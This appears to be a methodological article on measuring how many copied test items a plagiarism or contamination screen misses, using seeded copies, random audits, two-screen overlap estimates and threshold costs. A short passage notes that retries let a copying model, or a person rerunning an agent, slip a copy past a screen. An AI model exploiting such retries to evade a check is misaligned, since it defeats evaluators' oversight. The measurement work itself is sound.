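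After the team posted its results, the mathematician Wouter van Doorn pointed out that he had already published Aletheia's construction for Problem 935 in an online comment about a related problem on November 20, 2025. The log showed that Aletheia had not opened that page, and the comment was too recent to be in the model's training data. Aletheia had therefore not copied the comment, but its solution was not new.

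The same distinction applies to test questions. If a search finds an earlier version of a riddle, the riddle is useless as a new test item even if the model didn't copy it. But measuring how often models copy also requires checking whether the model could have had access to the earlier version. Publication dates can sometimes rule that out.

An unsuccessful search also proves more when many people have looked before. Feng and colleagues think most of the solved problems had stayed open because they were obscure, not difficult. AI systems have since settled much more famous questions. Epoch AI, a research group, lists the disproof of the unit distance conjecture in May 2026 and a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in July. Experts had worked on both for decades, so an overlooked solution is much less likely for these conjectures than for a minor Erdős problem. Newly written riddles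 are more like the minor problems, because few people have tried to catalogue riddles.

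## Measuring what a plagiarism screen misses

Suppose a screen flags 200 of 1,000 new test questions, and a person checks those 200 and finds that 160 are copies and 40 are false alarms. Nobody has checked the other 800 questions, so the screen may have missed anywhere from zero to hundreds of copies.

Many projects review only the items their screen flags. For *HEART-Bench*, Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had a language model write 11,000 memories for fictional characters, then ran an automated audit for six defects, including duplication. The audit passed 8,991 memories on the first try and another 1,935 after automatic rewriting. Experts reviewed the remaining 74 and found that 71 needed changes and 3 were false alarms. Their review shows that the flags they saw were mostly correct, but not how many of the 8,991 memories had a defect.

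An evaluator can estimate how many copies a screen misses by planting known copies, auditing a random sample of items that passed, or comparing the results of two screens.

### Planting known copies

A seeded item is a known item that the evaluator deliberately plants among new ones. The test goes as follows:

1. Draw known items at random from the bank and write disguised versions at each level of copying.
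2. Add original questions on the same topics, to measure false alarms.
3. Mix both into the batch without marking them, and run the whole screen, including any human review.
4. Count the results at each level, then remove the planted items.

If the screen catches 40 of 50 planted copies, its estimated detection rate is 80%, with a 95% interval of about 67% to 89%. The overall figure can hide large differences between levels, as in this invented breakdown:

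| Level of copying | Planted | Caught |
|---|---|---|
| Same words | 10 | 10 |
| Paraphrase | 10 | 10 |
| Changed names and numbers | 15 | 14 |
| Same problem, new story | 15 | 6 |

If three quarters of the real copies in a batch had new stories and the rest had changed names and numbers, this screen would catch only about 53% of them. The catch rate for new stories is also very uncertain, because the screen caught 6 out of 15, which gives an interval of 20% to 64%.

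Published tests show similar differences. The next table gives average results for three plagiarism detectors that Lee and colleagues tested on PlagBench.

| Detector | Verbatim copies caught | Paraphrases caught | Summaries caught | Originals wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPTZero | 37% | 3% | 1% | 0% |
| Prepostseo | 52% | 14% | 4% | 4% |
| Research detector from 2023 | 82% | 84% | 85% | 20% |

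GPTZero's overall accuracy was 57%, but only because half of the texts were original and it passed them all.

Model judges also miss some kinds of overlap more often than others. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, searched a model's training data for duplicates of programming test questions and checked their judge against 190 pairs they labelled by hand. The judge recognised at least 96% of the exact or equivalent pairs, but when one task was only part of the other, it missed 30% of the pairs from one benchmark and 17% from another.

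The planted copies should be about as long as the real items. *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection* reports that text-matching programs found long copied passages more often than short ones, so a test with whole paragraphs would be too easy for a screen meant for 22-word riddles. Some copies should be verbatim. Turnitin failed to report suspicious amounts of matching text even for unaltered paragraphs from student theses, apparently because it indexed too few theses. A missed verbatim copy therefore suggests a gap in the collection rather than a weakness in the matching. The evaluator can test a search beyond the bank by planting old riddles that the bank lacks.

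One disguised version of each item may not be enough. In *A Low Similarity Score Does Not Show Independence after Source-Conditioned Repository Rewriting*, AI agents rewrote software projects, with three runs under identical instructions for each combination of agent and project. In 7 of the 18 combinations, the three runs fell on both sides of a 25% similarity threshold.

The same study shows why the uncopied programs in the test need to be on the same topics as the copies. The rewrites kept 54% of the outside software libraries that the source programs used. When one of the researchers wrote a new program for each task without copying, those programs also contained 54% of the libraries, while unrelated programs contained only 10%. A test that compared the rewrites only with unrelated programs would therefore make shared libraries look like strong evidence of copying.

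*MathNet* (Wen, Zainal and colleagues, 2026) includes difficult originals in its test of mathematical search. For each known problem, a language model wrote one equivalent version and three lookalikes with different mathematics, at each of several levels of difficulty.

### How common copying is

The detection and false alarm rates alone don't show how many flags are wrong. The table applies a detection rate of 80% and a false alarm rate of 5% to two batches of 1,000 items.

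| | 200 copies in the batch | 20 copies in the batch |
|---|---|---|
| Copies caught | 160 | 16 |
| Copies that pass | 40 | 4 |
| Originals wrongly flagged | 40 | 49 |
| Share of flags that are wrong | 40 of 200 (20%) | 49 of 65 (75%) |
| Share of passed items that are copies | 40 of 800 (5%) | 4 of 935 (0.4%) |

The screen is equally accurate in both batches, but three quarters of its flags are wrong when copies are rare. An evaluator who saw only the flags might think the screen had gotten worse.

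The uncertainty in the detection rate matters most when copies are common. In a batch with 200 copies, the screen would miss 66 if its true detection rate were 67%, and 22 if it were 89%.

Like a judge's mistaken passes, a screen's misses add up when a model can replace rejected items. With 80% detection and five independent attempts, a model that always copies gets at least one copy past the screen 67% of the time. A person can also exploit retries by running an agent several times and publishing the least similar version. In the software study, the lowest similarity score among three runs was never above 17.2%, so that version would have stayed below the 25% threshold every time.

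### Auditing the items that passed

An audit tests the screen on copies that the candidate model actually made, rather than on copies that the evaluator planted and disguised. Suppose 800 items pass the screen, and a person picks 100 of them at random, searches thoroughly for their sources, and finds 5 copies. The estimate is then 40 copies among the 800, with a 95% interval of about 17 to 89. If the screen caught another 160 copies, its estimated detection rate is 160/200, or 80%, with a range of about 64% to 90%. *Pixelis* (2026) uses a random sample in this way to estimate how many near-duplicate images and videos remain after filtering.

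If an audit of 100 passed items finds no copies, up to about 3% of all the passed items could still be copies. In the batch with 4 copies among 935 passed items, an audit of 100 would miss all 4 about 64% of the time.

An evaluator who weights the results to correct for uneven sampling can sample more heavily just below the screen's threshold, which usually finds more copies for the same effort. Among the closest matches that Spiesberger and colleagues examined, the share of true duplicates rose from near zero at the lowest cosine similarities to 60–85% above 0.8. The sample still needs some low-scoring items, because structural copies can score low.

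The auditors also need to look beyond the matches the screen suggests, or they will repeat its misses. *CleanPatrick* (2025), a benchmark for cleaning image collections, built its list of near-duplicates by having people check pairs that an embedding search had proposed. When three experts later labelled 450 other pairs, they found 17 duplicates missing from the list. Three detection methods found 13, 6 and 3 of those 17.

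The 36 new research proposals in Gupta and Pruthi's expert review had already passed an automated literature check, so the review was also an audit of passed items. The published counts imply that source authors confirmed plagiarism in 7 of the 36, or 19%. Out of every 100 proposals, the check removes about 1 and would pass about 19 copies, so it detects at most about 5% of copies. With the same model, this type of check caught 51% of the copies the researchers had planted.

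This comparison is rough because the 36 proposals were not a random sample. The experts also counted proposals that mixed two or three papers as plagiarism, while the check compared each proposal with one paper at a time. But even if only the 4 closest copies count, the detection rate is at most about 8%. The planted copies were evidently much easier to catch than the real ones.

### Comparing two screens

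The overlap between two screens gives another estimate, using a method that biologists developed to count wild animals. Suppose one screen flags 60 confirmed copies, another flags 50, and 40 of these are the same. The first screen caught 40 of the second screen's 50 copies, which suggests a detection rate of 80%. If its 60 copies are 80% of the total, there are 75:

estimated total = 60 × 50 / 40 = 75

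Together the screens found 60 + 50 − 40 = 70 different copies, so the estimate is that both missed 5.

This assumes that a copy missed by one screen is no more likely than any other to be missed by the second. Two screens that both compare wording break this assumption. If the batch also contained 45 copies with new stories that neither screen could detect, the counts of 60, 50 and 40 would not change, so the estimate would still be 75 when the true total was 120. Model judges have the same problem when their errors are correlated.

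Spiesberger and colleagues ran several standard screens on confirmed duplicates of problems from the programming site Codeforces. A search for shared 50-character sequences caught 6.52% of the duplicates, and a search for shared 13-word sequences caught 6.09%. All the screens together caught only 10.87%.

For every 10,000 duplicates, the two searches caught 652 and 609, and all the screens together caught 1,087. The two searches must therefore have caught at least 652 + 609 − 1,087 = 174 of the same duplicates. With that overlap, the overlap formula gives a total of at most 652 × 609 / 174, or about 2,280, which is less than a quarter of the true number.

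The estimate can also be too high if the screens catch different kinds of copies. If one catches 50 paraphrases, the other catches 50 structural copies, and only 5 copies are caught by both, the formula gives an estimate of 500 copies. Calculating the overlap separately for each level of copying reduces this problem, but it can't reveal copies that neither screen can detect.

### Choosing a threshold

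A lower similarity threshold catches more copies but flags more originals, so the best choice depends on the cost of each error:

total cost = missed copies × cost of a miss + wrongly flagged originals × cost of a false alarm

The table uses invented detection and false alarm rates for a batch of 1,000 items, 200 of which are copies. The less serious error has a weight of 1 and the more serious one has a weight of 10.

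| Threshold | Copies caught | Originals flagged | Cost if misses are expensive | Cost if false alarms are expensive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 95% | 20% | 260 | 1,610 |
| 0.80 | 80% | 5% | 440 | 440 |
| 0.90 | 50% | 1% | 1,008 | 180 |

The lowest threshold is best if a copied question could spoil an important exam and a flag only makes a person compare two questions. The highest is best if the screen automatically discards items that are expensive to write. The best threshold also depends on the number of copies. With only 20 in the batch and misses still treated as the worse error, the weighted errors total 206, 89 and about 110, so the best threshold rises to 0.80.

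A threshold from another project may have been chosen to avoid the opposite error. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) describes a filter that collects paraphrases as training data, where including a wrong pair does more harm than missing a true one. At a strict setting, about 92% of the pairs it accepted were true paraphrases, but it found only 6.5% of all true paraphrases. A plagiarism screen with the same setting would miss over 93% of paraphrased copies.

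A threshold tuned on paraphrases is also unlikely to work for structural copies, which share much less wording with their sources. *Retrieved but not ranked* (Rashid and Kellis, 2026) used embeddings to search MathNet's 117,088 entries for the sources of 500 disguised problems. One embedding model ranked 97.6% of the sources in the top ten when the disguises were light, but only 55.4% when they were heavy. For a second model, the share fell from 95.2% to 21.0%.

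In one example, a problem that differed from the original only by a reversed inequality sign had a cosine similarity of 0.860. A true copy with renamed variables scored 0.821, so no threshold could separate the two correctly.

Adding a judge didn't solve this. Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the best match from the first embedding model's top ten, and the published figures imply that it picked the right source for about 62% of the lightly disguised problems and 3% of the heavily disguised ones.

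Some filters let structural copies through on purpose. *ThinkRetrieve* (2026) removes stored problems whose cosine similarity to a test question is above 0.90, but keeps structurally similar ones as examples for the model to reason from. A plagiarism screen with the same threshold would let through the structural copies that a psychologist wants to exclude.

The evaluator should check the threshold at each level of copying, and use a different method, such as comparing solutions, where no threshold works. Tuning the threshold on one set of planted copies and measuring detection on another keeps the evaluator from overstating the detection rate.

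### What to report

Readers need the following details to judge a screen:

- the version, date and size of the item bank
- the definition of a copy, with an example of each level
- the matching method, including the version and host of any model, since Rashid and Kellis got different top-ten results from two hosts of the same embedding model
- the threshold and the reason for choosing it
- the number of copies planted and caught at each level
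- the number of originals tested and wrongly flagged, and whether they were on the same topics as the known items
- any searches beyond the bank, with the places, queries and dates
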